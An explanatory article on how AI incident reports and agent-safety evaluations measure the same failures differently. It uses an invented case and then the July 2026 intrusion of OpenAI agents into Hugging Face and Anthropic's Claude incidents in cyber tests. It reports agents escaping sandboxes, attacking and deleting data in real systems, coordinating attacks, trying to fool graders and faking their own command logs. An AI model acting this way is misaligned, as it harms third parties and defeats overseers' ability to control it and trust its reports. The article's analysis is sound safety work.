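# Why incident reports and agent-safety evaluations describe the same AI agent failures differently

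## What incident reports and agent-safety evaluations record

An AI agent is a language-model system that pursues a task over several steps by using tools such as a shell, a browser or a database. Its sanctioned scope is the set of actions and resources its operator allows it. Agents sometimes act outside that scope. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) recounts that between May and September 2026, the developers of leading models disclosed a series of such events, while researchers published dozens of new benchmarks that measure the same sort of behaviour.

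An incident report describes a particular event in which an AI system caused harm, could have caused harm, or acted beyond its permission. In an agent-safety evaluation, testers have agents act over several steps in a constructed environment and score them by stated criteria, usually as a rate. The two are hard to compare, even when both concern the same agent making the same mistake.

### One invented failure, written up twice

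In an invented case, a company asks a coding agent to repair a script that updates customer orders. The operator tells the agent to work on the test database and leave the live production database, which customers depend on, alone. The agent fails to get the script working on the test data, connects to production, and overwrites 3,000 order records.

The company's engineers write an incident report covering the damage, cause and remedy of a single event. They write that an agent overwrote 3,000 records on a Tuesday evening, and customers could not see their orders for four hours. The cause was a production login that the agent could read from its workspace. The engineers restored the records from a backup, removed the login, and now require a human to approve any change to a live database.

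A team of testers builds a copy of the situation and runs the same agent through it 200 times. They publish the results in one line as "55% success, 7% violations".

| How the run ended | Runs | Where it went in the published line |
|---|---|---|
| Agent completed the task within scope | 110 | 55% success |
| Out-of-scope effect | 14 | 7% violations |
| Safe stop | 26 | nowhere |
| Agent exhausted its budget | 50 | nowhere |

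The 38% of runs not counted as successes include two different outcomes, though most readers will take them all to be failures. In 26 runs the agent made a safe stop, meaning that it said it could not do the task within scope, or asked a human, and took no further action. This is roughly what the operator would have wanted, but whether it was the best available result depends on whether the task was possible on the test database. An infeasible task is one that no agent can complete within the sanctioned scope, either because the designers intended that or because they made a mistake. A safe stop is the right answer to an infeasible task, but an agent that gave it every time would score 0% success on such tasks.

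In the other 50 runs the agent used up its budget, meaning the number of attempts, steps, tokens (the word fragments that a language model reads and writes) or minutes that it gets before the testers cut it off. It had neither finished nor given up. Given longer, it might have finished, or stopped, or gone into production. If all 50 runs had eventually gone wrong, the violation rate would have been 64 in 200, or 32%. So the 7% holds for this particular budget, and a reader has no way to tell where between 7% and 32% a longer test would have come out. (Even that range assumes that the agent would not have behaved differently had it known it had more time.)

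The table doesn't show out-of-scope attempts that were blocked. An out-of-scope attempt is an action aimed at something outside the sanctioned scope, whether or not it succeeds. It becomes an out-of-scope effect if the environment lets the agent reach or change something outside that scope. The testers counted 14 effects. In 36 other runs, the agent also tried to reach production, but the database refused the connection. The agent carried on, and the testers classified each run by how it later ended. With those runs included, the agent tried to leave its scope in 50 of 200 runs, or a quarter.

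The boundary yield is the probability that the environment lets an out-of-scope attempt take effect. Here an attempt took effect in 14 of the 50 runs that had one, so the yield is 28% counted by runs (and lower counted by attempts, if the agent sometimes tried more than once). Multiplying that by the 25% of runs in which the agent tried gives the 7% violation rate. The same agent would have scored 25% if the database had accepted every connection, and 0% if it had refused them all, which would have made the agent look perfectly safe. The 25% attempt rate is the useful figure for deciding whether to trust this agent, and the 28% yield is the useful one for checking the company's access controls.

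Real testers make these omissions too. Of the 102 agent evaluations that Bouke audited, 79 did not separate an exhausted budget from a failure.

The incident report also has a gap, because the engineers know only about the attempt that worked. The agent may have tried on a dozen earlier evenings and had its connection refused each time, but nobody looked into it because a refused connection breaks nothing. Bouke found the same gap throughout the public record. People write reports after an attempt has had an effect, so they record the one that succeeded and usually don't say how many failed.

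Some testers use the word "violations" to include reward hacking, which is earning a task's score in a way its designers did not intend. For example, an agent might rewrite the check on its own script instead of fixing the script, without affecting any production system. Comparing such a test with a set of incidents requires a crosswalk, a table that maps the categories of one classification onto those of another.

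### Incident reporting began with accidents

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514, inbound to Dulles Airport near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing everyone on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, according to NASA's *The Case for Confidential Incident Reporting Systems*, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same accident at the same place. The United pilots told their company, which warned its other pilots, but there was no channel for warning pilots at other airlines.

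The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began work in April 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report what went wrong, in confidence and with some protection from penalties. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system, but NASA runs it because the FAA realized that people would be reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that enforces the rules.

The United crew experienced a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. The system exists largely for such events. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) points out that some definitions of an AI incident include near misses, while others, including the EU's legal definition, do not. In the invented case, a refused connection at the company would have been a near miss, and nobody would have had to record it under the narrower definitions.

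Computer security supplied a second model. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) list gives every publicly disclosed software weakness a number, so that people at different firms know they mean the same one. Unlike a plane crash, a weakness may cause no harm for years because nobody exploits it. Catalogues of AI failures follow both models, so they mix realized harm, which a real party suffered, with demonstrations that harm was possible. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) labels the two separately for this reason.

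In *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) named aviation and CVE as inspirations for the AI Incident Database, a public collection that groups all documents about one event under one number. Incident 3, the crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, had 18 reports at the time. According to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), the database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports by October 2025.

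McGregor was writing for product managers, risk officers, engineers and researchers, and he wanted the database to show what can go wrong when someone deploys a system. One well-described case is enough for that. A manager planning a recommender for children can read that YouTube Kids once recommended inappropriate videos, and write a requirement against it without knowing how often it happened.

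The editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (2025) reports that the AI Incident Database treats an event as a "variant" of an earlier one if it has similar causes and harms. Sidhu and colleagues still consider it an open question whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. If the invented agent had overwritten records at three companies in one night, one editor might reasonably enter one incident and another editor might enter three.

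### Evaluation began with benchmarks

Agent-safety evaluations developed from the machine-learning benchmark, a fixed set of problems and one scoring rule, applied to every model so that researchers can compare the scores. Their audience is researchers and developers who are deciding what to fix or release. Testers can run an evaluation before anything has gone wrong. The designers decide beforehand whether to count runs, tasks or attempts, and the testers know the total (200 runs, for example), so they have the denominator for a failure rate.

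Older benchmarks tested whether a model could label an image or answer an exam question, and each answer was right or wrong. The habit of sorting runs into success and failure probably comes from these benchmarks. It suits agents badly because an agent can complete its task and still cause damage along the way. Newer designs account for this. AgentDojo, which Kumar and colleagues describe as a suite of 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases, checks the state of the environment after the agent has acted rather than relying on its text alone.

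Still, designers can only build the situations they have thought of. Sidhu and colleagues' main argument for collecting incidents is that testing before release covers failures somebody anticipated, under controlled conditions, while deployment produces others. In the example, the testers included a forbidden production database in their environment because they already suspected that an agent might access it.

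Testers and incident reporters also keep different evidence. Testers can log every step of every run, though they often publish only the totals. A company may have equally good logs of an incident, but outsiders seldom see them. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) argue that public incident data is too limited to show why an agent failed. It usually lacks the agent's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out as it works) and browsing history, which companies regard as sensitive. Ezell and colleagues want developers and deployers to keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the agent's tools, and to give investigators access on request.

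### Why a collection of incidents has no failure rate

A rate needs a denominator. Aviation analysts divide accidents by departures or flight hours, as the National Research Council's *An Assessment of NASA's National Aviation Operations Monitoring Service* (2009) sets out, and airlines know how many flights they operate. For AI systems the corresponding number is mostly missing. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, observe that analysts rarely know how many people use a given system or how many decisions it automates. They name three things that a raw count of incidents runs together. As a simple product:

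recorded incidents = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × share of harms that somebody reports

Exposure here means the opportunity for harm, measured for instance by the number of agent runs. If recorded incidents double in a year, any of the three factors could have doubled, and an analyst can't tell which from the incident count alone.

The number of incident reports can rise while danger falls, so it is not a reliable measure of danger. In its early days, the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month. By 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, it received 8,841 a month, about 22 times as many. Flying became much safer over roughly the same decades, and McGregor cites an 81-fold fall in deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

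The FAA recommends using incident reports to find hazards but advises against using them to work out distributions or trends. NASA warns that voluntary reports are not a representative sample of the underlying events.

The gap is also hard to fill. NASA tried by asking pilots in a survey how many events of each type they had experienced, so that analysts could compute event rates and trends. *Safety survey yields unreliable data* (Wood, 2009) reported that a 2009 review advised against using the results to measure either. Flight recorders do better because an airline can collect data from every flight of a properly equipped plane, whether or not anyone thinks the flight is worth reporting. But the National Research Council notes that the recorders do not show what the pilot intended.

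A log of every run would be an agent's closest equivalent to a flight recorder, and the chain of thought might supply some of the missing information about what the agent intended. However, Ezell and colleagues cite an experiment in which developers penalized a model for reasoning about reward hacking, and the penalty could lead the model to hide the behaviour instead.

AI incident databases also give an incomplete count of incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, lists among its limitations that the databases depend on media coverage, so they miss unreported incidents and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which covers 1,331 incidents involving children, adds that relying on media coverage favours sudden, alarming events over harms that build up slowly.

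A single entry in an incident database can represent almost any amount of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in American users who had come for support. The two matching entries for 2024 represented two cases, while the twelve for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025. The 2025 total seems to be so high mostly because three of the entries were composites, one of which drew on a statement by OpenAI about its users. Such a database can provide only a lower bound on the true harm.

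### Why a test rate does not measure harm

Nor can a test's failure rate, by itself, predict how many incidents a company will have. Suppose the company in the example gives its agent 10,000 jobs a month. Applying the test's 7% rate would give 700 intrusions into production a month. That is far too high, because every test run put a forbidden database within the agent's reach and included a job that gave it a reason to use the database, and most of the company's jobs have neither. The company's controls will also fail at a higher or lower rate than the testers' did. A forecast would require knowing how many real jobs resemble the test and how often the company's own controls hold.

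They would also need to know how much harm an effect would do outside the test. An effect might be reading one row or deleting a whole table, and neither causes any loss in a sealed copy. Evidence from aviation gives little reason to expect that counts of violations could predict harm without this information. The National Research Council found that even changes in the rates of real incidents and nonfatal accidents had not been shown to predict changes in the rate of fatal accidents. A violation in a test environment is at least one step further from harm than a real incident.

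### When the incident happens inside the test

Incident reports and agent-safety evaluations sometimes cover the same runs. Of the 22 agent incidents that Bouke collected, 12 occurred in evaluations and only one in ordinary deployment. In many of these cases the environment was less isolated than the testers believed, and the agent reached a real system.

Suppose that had happened in the invented test, and one of the 14 runs had reached the real company's database. The testers' figure would still be 7%. The company would write its incident report about that one run, and a reader who saw both documents could easily mistake them for two independent pieces of evidence against the agent. Test results also appear in incident databases. Three of the twelve entries for 2025 that Mengesha and colleagues matched were reports of safety tests. When an incident happens during an evaluation, the evaluator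 can say how many other runs there were, which helps anyone trying to work out a rate.

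## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026 in five accounts

In July 2026, OpenAI tested how well its models could attack software. It intended the agents to have no contact with each other or the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, some of them found ways around both restrictions, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into production systems (the ones that serve real users) at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They took credentials, some internal data and four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI found evidence on 20 July that they were its own, and announced this the next day.

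Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) is a notice to its users. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, is for security staff and AI researchers. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out the same day. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, wrote it after working on OpenAI's premises. The AI Incident Database's *ExploitGym* page summarizes the event as Incident 1604. The fifth account is the score a run would receive on ExploitGym, the benchmark the agents were working on, under the rules in Wang, Schiller and colleagues' *ExploitGym* (2026).

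| Account | Unit | Stated cause | Stopping | Agents' awareness of being out of scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | One breach, over 17,000 logged events | Weaknesses in its dataset processing | Hugging Face closed the weaknesses and revoked credentials | Not covered |
| OpenAI, technical report | One incident; also tasks | Inadequate controls; impossible tasks, persistence, messages between agents | Agents rarely gave up; OpenAI halted the evaluation on 20 July | Agents openly planned to deceive the grader; no figure for the attack itself |
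| METR | Agents and messages | Agents with impossible tasks wanted to fool the scorer | One agent declined; many runs ended abruptly, for unknown reasons | Agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope |
| AI Incident Database | One incident, 12 reports | A vulnerability in software serving the test environment | Hugging Face contained the activity | Not covered |
| ExploitGym score | Task | None | Counts as failure | Not scored |

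### One intruder or 700

Hugging Face was the target of the intrusion. Its staff describe a single "actor" running an agent system and measure its activity in logged events. Their later timeline, excerpted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters and still attributes them to "an autonomous AI agent".

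METR had the agents' transcripts and counts every run as a separate agent. By that count, roughly 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. About 95% of the attackers were copies of an internal research model, and 5% were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also offers to the public. An account that describes one intruder can therefore refer to the same event as one that describes 700.

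METR counted an agent among the 700 if it attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly instrumental to the attack, such as searching the internet for exposed credentials. The figure is therefore closer to a count of out-of-scope attempts than of successful break-ins. OpenAI measures effects, but in machines and files rather than agents. It reports that agents ran code on 41 of the "workers" that process datasets for Hugging Face. None of the accounts gives the number of agents whose attempts took effect, so nobody can calculate a boundary yield for Hugging Face's defences.

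The participation rate also depends heavily on the denominator. The 700 agents that joined the attack were 58% of the 1,200 on the board. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, METR found that over 90% joined. But OpenAI had launched at least tens of thousands of agents and withheld the exact number. The attackers were 3.5% of the total if there were 20,000 agents and 0.9% if there were 80,000, and even a share this small was enough to breach another company. The overall share measures how often a run ends up in an attack, while the 90% figure better reflects what happens once agents are in contact with each other.

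The accounts also disagree about when the incident began. The AI Incident Database dates it to 11 July, and Hugging Face's first recovered action is from 9 July. OpenAI starts the main story on 8 July but describes earlier events going back to the spring:

- On 8 May, a training run gave an agent a spreadsheet task that depended on files it could not reach. The agent tried to get to the internet through an internal service for installing software, and failed.
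- By 26 May, other agents had succeeded.
- On 27 June, responders traced unusual network activity to an ExploitGym run, and the on-call staff advised that they did not need to stop it.
- On 4 July, the agents' activity brought down the internal service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July, the day before agents reached the internet again.

The failed attempt of 8 May was a near miss, and the public learned of it only because later attempts led to a breach. An editor could reasonably record these events as one incident or as four or five. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

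### Where each account puts the cause

On 16 July, Hugging Face traced the breach to a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in its processing system. It did not know which model the intruder was using, but guessed that it was either an openly available model without restrictions or a commercial one tricked into ignoring its safety rules. It treated the event as the arrival of the AI-driven attacker that the security industry had been expecting. That was a sensible reading of the logs, which recorded the agents' actions but not the test they were trying to pass.

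OpenAI's technical report explains the agents' conduct in two ways, each with its own vocabulary. In the security chapters, OpenAI writes that agents "escalated privileges" and moved "laterally" through networks, and it blames controls that were too weak for what the models could do. In the chapter on alignment (getting models to pursue what their developers intend), it calls the same conduct "reward hacking" and "misaligned behavior", which "persistence" can amplify. It blames this on a rare combination of impossible tasks, models that kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal.

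OpenAI also looked for the origins of the behaviour in training. It found cases where a model had earned reward by probing its surroundings for tools it was not supposed to have. The rate of such probing rose over one of the training runs behind the main model. This suggests that the agents already had this tendency before the evaluation, and that the evaluation gave them an unusually good opportunity to act on it. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much each contributed to the result.

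If an analyst files this event only under privilege escalation, a search for reward hacking will miss it, and vice versa. A crosswalk between the two vocabularies that assigns each event only one category would lose half of OpenAI's explanation.

The accounts also differ factually on what the agents were trying to get from Hugging Face. OpenAI's first statement (2026) said they were looking for test solutions. Hugging Face's later timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), similarly calls the intrusion an attempt to cheat the evaluation and mentions the reference solutions the agents expected to find. The AI Incident Database repeats that the models accessed test solutions. OpenAI's August report still describes agents looking for solutions online.

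METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to learn how the scorer (the program that marks each run) worked so that they could fool it. It had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these agents, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' transcripts. When the classifier had to pick one main motive per agent, it labelled about 60% as interested in the scorer and about 30% as interested in solutions or transcripts. METR did not inspect the labels in detail and warns that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The evidence therefore favours the scorer as the main motive but does not rule out that the agents mainly wanted solutions or transcripts. The difference matters for prevention because hiding the answer keys would do little to deter an agent that is looking for the scorer.

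### What the agents wrote about scope, and why so few stopped

In late July, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models may not have considered their work cheating. The transcripts that METR read a few days later suggest otherwise. One agent wrote in its chain of thought, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." The instructions told agents to use one specified vulnerability and warned that any other approach would fail. METR found no agent that concluded that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of the task.

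METR does not give a rate for how often agents recognized that they were out of scope. It checked for this in between 10 and 30 of the roughly 285 transcripts it had at the time. So it is well supported that agents often recognized it, but not that all 700 did. OpenAI adds related evidence that models sometimes tried to erase or alter their records so that the automated grader would not detect how they had obtained an answer, and said so very explicitly in their chains of thought.

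Recognizing the boundary rarely changed what an agent did. METR describes one agent that called the activity malicious and stayed out of it. Another kept investigating with unauthorized credentials but refrained from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines. A third asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset, then dropped the idea when another agent objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to gain access).

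Many agents kept going after concluding that their task was impossible, a conclusion that could have led them to stop safely. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR searched all of its roughly 1,300 transcripts for agents that considered alerting a human and found between three and six, none of which did so. Some wrote that they had no user to notify, but they did not look for another way to report.

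OpenAI had trained the main model to be persistent, and reports that its models rarely gave up on any ExploitGym task. The evaluation had no easy, rewarded way to stop, so it is hard to know whether the agents would have taken one.

Many runs have no final outcome. At around 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large fraction of the agents on the board stopped running simultaneously, including all of the main coordinators of the attack. METR does not know why, but it suspects that an outside process killed them, because the agents had not been discussing many budgets running out at once. These runs would need their own row in the invented example's table, because they had not finished, made a safe stop or, as far as METR can tell, exhausted their budget. The remaining agents lost access when Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July. OpenAI stopped its ExploitGym evaluations a week later.

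### What ExploitGym would have scored

Each ExploitGym task gives an agent a program with a known vulnerability and an input that triggers it. The agent has to turn that input into a working attack that runs code it should not be able to run. As proof, it retrieves a "flag", a secret piece of data that the target protects. Under Wang and colleagues' rules, a run succeeds if the agent submits the correct flag and a second AI agent, the judge, reads the record and finds that the first agent used the intended vulnerability.

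METR reports that OpenAI ran the benchmark without the judge, so that a correct flag was enough. The two versions can be applied to some possible runs:

| What the agent does | Published rules | Flag only |
|---|---|---|
| Exploits the target as intended | Success | Success |
| Attacks Hugging Face, then exploits the target as intended | Success | Success |
| Submits a correct flag obtained another way | Failure | Success |
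| Attacks Hugging Face and submits no correct flag | Failure | Failure |
| Reports that the task is impossible and stops | Failure | Failure |

The score can't distinguish between the last two rows, even though that difference would matter most to the operator, or between the first two. There is no particular reason for a benchmark of attacking ability to record what happens to third parties, and Wang and colleagues caution that a higher score does not necessarily mean a safer model. But a reader who had only the scores from July couldn't tell that the incident had happened.

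Within hours, agents on the board had worked out how to produce correct flags without attacking their targets. OpenAI was not running a judge, so by METR's account the agents could have submitted these flags and received full marks. They didn't, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected a judge to disqualify them. The attack on Hugging Face grew out of their efforts to deceive the judge they expected.

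The records also use the word "scope" differently. Wang and colleagues place the flag outside the agent's "authorized scope", so an agent must leave that scope to succeed. In incident-reporting terms, attacking the assigned target was within the agents' sanctioned scope and attacking Hugging Face was outside it. A crosswalk that treated the two uses as equivalent would count every success on the benchmark as a violation.

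The published scores also come from much shorter runs. Wang and colleagues gave agents two hours per task, and the best model solved 157 of 898 tasks (17%). Some of OpenAI's agents had budgets large enough to run for days.

### How unsolved tasks dominated the message board

OpenAI reports that no model has ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks, or 22%. Yet 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from those 198. The total matches the ExploitGym paper, which lists 520 tasks on ordinary programs, 185 on a browser component and 193 on the Linux kernel. (Readers may also come across a total of 869, which does not fit this breakdown.)

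To compare the two groups fairly, one has to allow for their sizes. Suppose agents discussed T different tasks. Then the share of never-solved tasks that came up is 0.93T/198, and the share of the other 700 is 0.07T/700. Dividing the first by the second removes the unknown T:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

A never-solved task was about 47 times as likely to come up on the board as one that at least one model had solved. With a total of 869 tasks, the ratio would be 45, so the discrepancy hardly matters. If the 93% refers to distinct tasks, T is at most about 212, because only 198 tasks were never solved, and at most about 15 of the other 700 tasks came up.

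The figures count tasks, and many agents worked on each one. A task is counted once whether one agent mentioned it or a hundred did, so the figures don't show that an agent with an unsolvable task was 47 times as likely to misbehave. Calculating a ratio of attempts would require the number of runs in each group and the number of those runs that reached the board, and OpenAI published neither.

An agent stops when it solves its task, but one that can't solve it may keep searching until its budget runs out. Agents with never-solved tasks therefore probably had many more hours to find the board. Part of the 47 may be due to that extra time, and part to a greater willingness to go outside the permitted scope when the task can't be solved within it.

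OpenAI's data on reasoning budgets are consistent with this. The company gave agents different amounts of reasoning, some far beyond what its public products allow, and plotted participation in the board against reasoning effort. It reports that participation could rise with effort and task difficulty, but gives no rates in the text. A test that stopped every agent after two hours might have found far less of this behaviour in the same model.

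"Never solved" also differs from "impossible". METR cites an estimate by ExploitGym's developers that around 30% to 40% of the targets cannot be exploited through the intended vulnerability. That would be 269 to 359 tasks, well above the 198 that were never solved. OpenAI's tally of correct answers may include flags that models obtained by other routes, since it had no judge to reject them. If so, some of the 700 "solvable" tasks could not be exploited as intended either, and the two groups in the ratio are less distinct than they look.

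### From the incident to an evaluation

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation that measures a model's propensity to compromise infrastructure while working on ExploitGym tasks, in an attempt to turn a single event into a rate. OpenAI has published only relative results. It measured the baseline with the lighter, generic instructions it uses to evaluate research models. The propensity can fall more than a hundredfold with ChatGPT's harness (the software that connects a model to its tools) and standing instructions, and to below 1% of the baseline with those of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. OpenAI calls the Codex experiments preliminary.

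A relative drop means little without the baseline. A hundredfold reduction would leave 50 compromises in 10,000 runs if half of the baseline runs compromised infrastructure, but only two if 2% did. OpenAI does not report the baseline rate, the number of runs, the models, the budgets or the share of never-solved tasks. It also doesn't define "compromise" precisely enough to show whether a blocked attempt counts.

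For a comparison with July, it would be just as important to know whether the tested agents could communicate, because the runs in the incident were not independent. METR found that participation among agents on the board rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent discovered a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers. An evaluation that runs each agent alone measures how often an agent starts an attack but misses the agents that would only have joined one. Multiplying its rate by tens of thousands of runs could then badly underestimate the number of attackers.

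The reduction also concerns a different setting from the one where the incident occurred. It gives some reassurance to customers who use ChatGPT or Codex. It would apply to OpenAI's next internal test only if OpenAI used the same protections there, and testers deliberately remove some of them when measuring a model's maximum ability.

OpenAI also tested two safeguards on the incident after the fact. It found that the review system it offers in Codex would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested. It also claims that its current monitoring of chains of thought would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. These checks show that the evidence was detectable, but not how staff would have responded to an alert. On 27 June, staff received an alert and let the run continue.

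### What the outside investigators could see

The three investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI set the period they could examine, 26 June to 13 July, and agreed with them on seven questions. That scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the effectiveness of its safeguards, and its response. The investigators could not query the main model, which OpenAI had also withdrawn from its own researchers. OpenAI could redact anything that was not public, and it limited direct quotations from chains of thought to thirty.

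The obvious objection is that a company under investigation should not choose the dates or edit the findings. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but accepted free use of its models, worth around $400,000. METR also admits that its investigators were aware a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some of their decisions on drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions, and says that OpenAI made no redactions important to them other than those marked in the report. Readers have to take METR's word for the second claim, but without OpenAI's cooperation the investigators would have had no transcripts.

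METR's findings depended on how many transcripts it could access. OpenAI estimated that METR's first 285 or so transcripts contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. When METR asked for broader data on 3 August, OpenAI at first preferred to acknowledge the gap and publish, because collecting everything would take substantial time. It later supplied about 1,200 transcripts, partly overlapping with the first set, and METR estimates that the final collection covers a little over 90% of activity on the board. The investigators learned only then that agents had successfully faked some of the records of their own commands. The faking appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, all in small tests.

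Most transcripts were extremely long, so METR delegated much of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. These agents made errors and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, the analysis did not say that an attacker's innocuous description of a malicious code change was deceptive. METR saw no sign that its own agents were lying but could not rule it out.

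Some of the rates also depended on how the criteria were worded. Under METR's main classification, at least 20% of agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, while earlier and looser versions gave about 50%. The broad findings, such as the existence of the board and the scale of the attack, rest on several kinds of evidence and are much more reliable than such percentages.

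METR did not examine three questions it had listed in an earlier proposal for such investigations: how training had produced the behaviour, whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. OpenAI's own report covers some of the training history, but METR had not seen that report before publication and did not check its claims.

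## Claude's unauthorized actions in cyber tests, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute reported them

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic began searching the records of its own cyber tests for similar incidents. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), dated 30 July, describes three incidents in which its Claude models entered the systems of real organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), dated 9 September, adds a fourth and examines the models' reasoning.

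All four incidents happened in capture-the-flag exercises built by an outside company, Irregular. In these exercises, an agent has to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had given them access. Anthropic did not tell them which systems were in scope.

| Model | What it did outside the exercise | How the run ended |
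|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional one, copied user data and deleted a user account | In the run Anthropic studied most closely, the company's system stopped responding |
| Claude Mythos 5 (one run) | Published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security firm's database | The session timed out |
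| Internal research model (one run) | Lost contact with its target, then broke into an unrelated company's systems | The model recognized a real company and stopped attacking it |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 (one run) | Tried to abort, then took control of an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | The token budget ran out |

### From operational failure to misalignment

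In July, Anthropic put most of the blame on the test environment, calling the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". Its models had believed, "arguably reasonably", that the real systems they found were simulated. Anthropic criticized the lengths Mythos 5 went to in publishing its package, but said only that this fell short of ideal behavior.

In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgment and conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said they were. It now attributes the models' conduct to two kinds of misalignment: biased reasoning (interpreting evidence selectively to justify carrying on) and recklessness (pursuing the task even when this could cause harm).

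The clearest evidence for biased reasoning is that Mythos 5 could recognize signs of real systems when it was not in the middle of an attack. Researchers showed separate copies of the model the tool results from the incident, one at a time and without context, and the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. In the original run, the model had clearly read a result as a sign of the real internet only three times, or for about 1% of its actions. It had attributed 72% to the simulation and did not address whether the systems were real in the other 27%.

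The evidence that Mythos 5 was being insincere is weaker. When researchers asked whether it was causing real harm, it admitted the possibility in 13% of its answers, and in 27% when they described the question as a private note its operators would not read. Tools for interpreting its internal activity showed some hints of doubts it had not written down, but Anthropic considers these results inconclusive. Anthropic found no sign that the model was explicitly aware of misleading anyone.

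Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognized that the company was real but assumed that the organizers had arranged for it to take part. When Anthropic replayed the moment of discovery, the model acted against the company in about 69% of replays. The rate was almost the same (67%) when Anthropic added a record showing that the business was long established. A notice on the company's system that access was not permitted reduced the rate to 23%, and in nearly all of those cases the model read without changing anything. A firm instruction from the operator reduced the rate to zero. Opus 4.7 was wrong about its permission, whereas Mythos 5 believed, or claimed to believe, that its victims did not exist. A category such as "believed it was part of the exercise" would cover both mistakes, but a clear statement of who owns a system would probably help more with the first than with the second.

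The September assessment therefore corrects only part of the July report. Anthropic still calls the configuration error the proximate cause and thinks proper isolation would have prevented the incidents, but it no longer infers that the models behaved more or less reasonably because the environment was faulty.

The two accounts also differ on which incident was worst. In July, Anthropic said the Opus 4.7 runs had the most serious impact. In September, it was most concerned about Mythos 5, even though that model's package had probably reached only security firms that install new software to inspect it. These judgments are compatible because Anthropic ranked the incidents by damage in July and by conduct in September. The July report mentions extracted credentials and access to several hundred rows of data, and the September assessment adds that Opus 4.7 deleted a user account.

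Anthropic carried out both investigations itself and used Claude models to grade many of the results. It has since agreed to give METR access to transcripts and staff for an independent investigation, initially for eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published findings from that investigation yet. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that METR's 5 November report on Anthropic is about AI research and is separate from the inquiry into the hacking incidents. For now, the main reason to trust the September account is that Anthropic had little to gain by replacing a milder explanation with a harsher one.

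### Why 481 million transcripts give no better rate than 141,006

The July total of 141,006 covers the evaluation runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have reached the internet. Six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, were part of the three incidents. The automated search behind that total missed a group of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts for METR, and the fourth incident was among them. The July counts of incidents and of runs with internet access were therefore both too low, and Anthropic has not published a corrected total for the runs.

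Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs, tests unrelated to hacking, and logs of the helper agents that models use for parts of a task. A first scan picked out 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents again and, according to Anthropic, no others of similar or worse severity.

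Seven runs in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July rate, even though Anthropic now knew of more incidents. The rate fell because Anthropic had added a huge number of transcripts, most of which showed no sign that the model had reached the internet.

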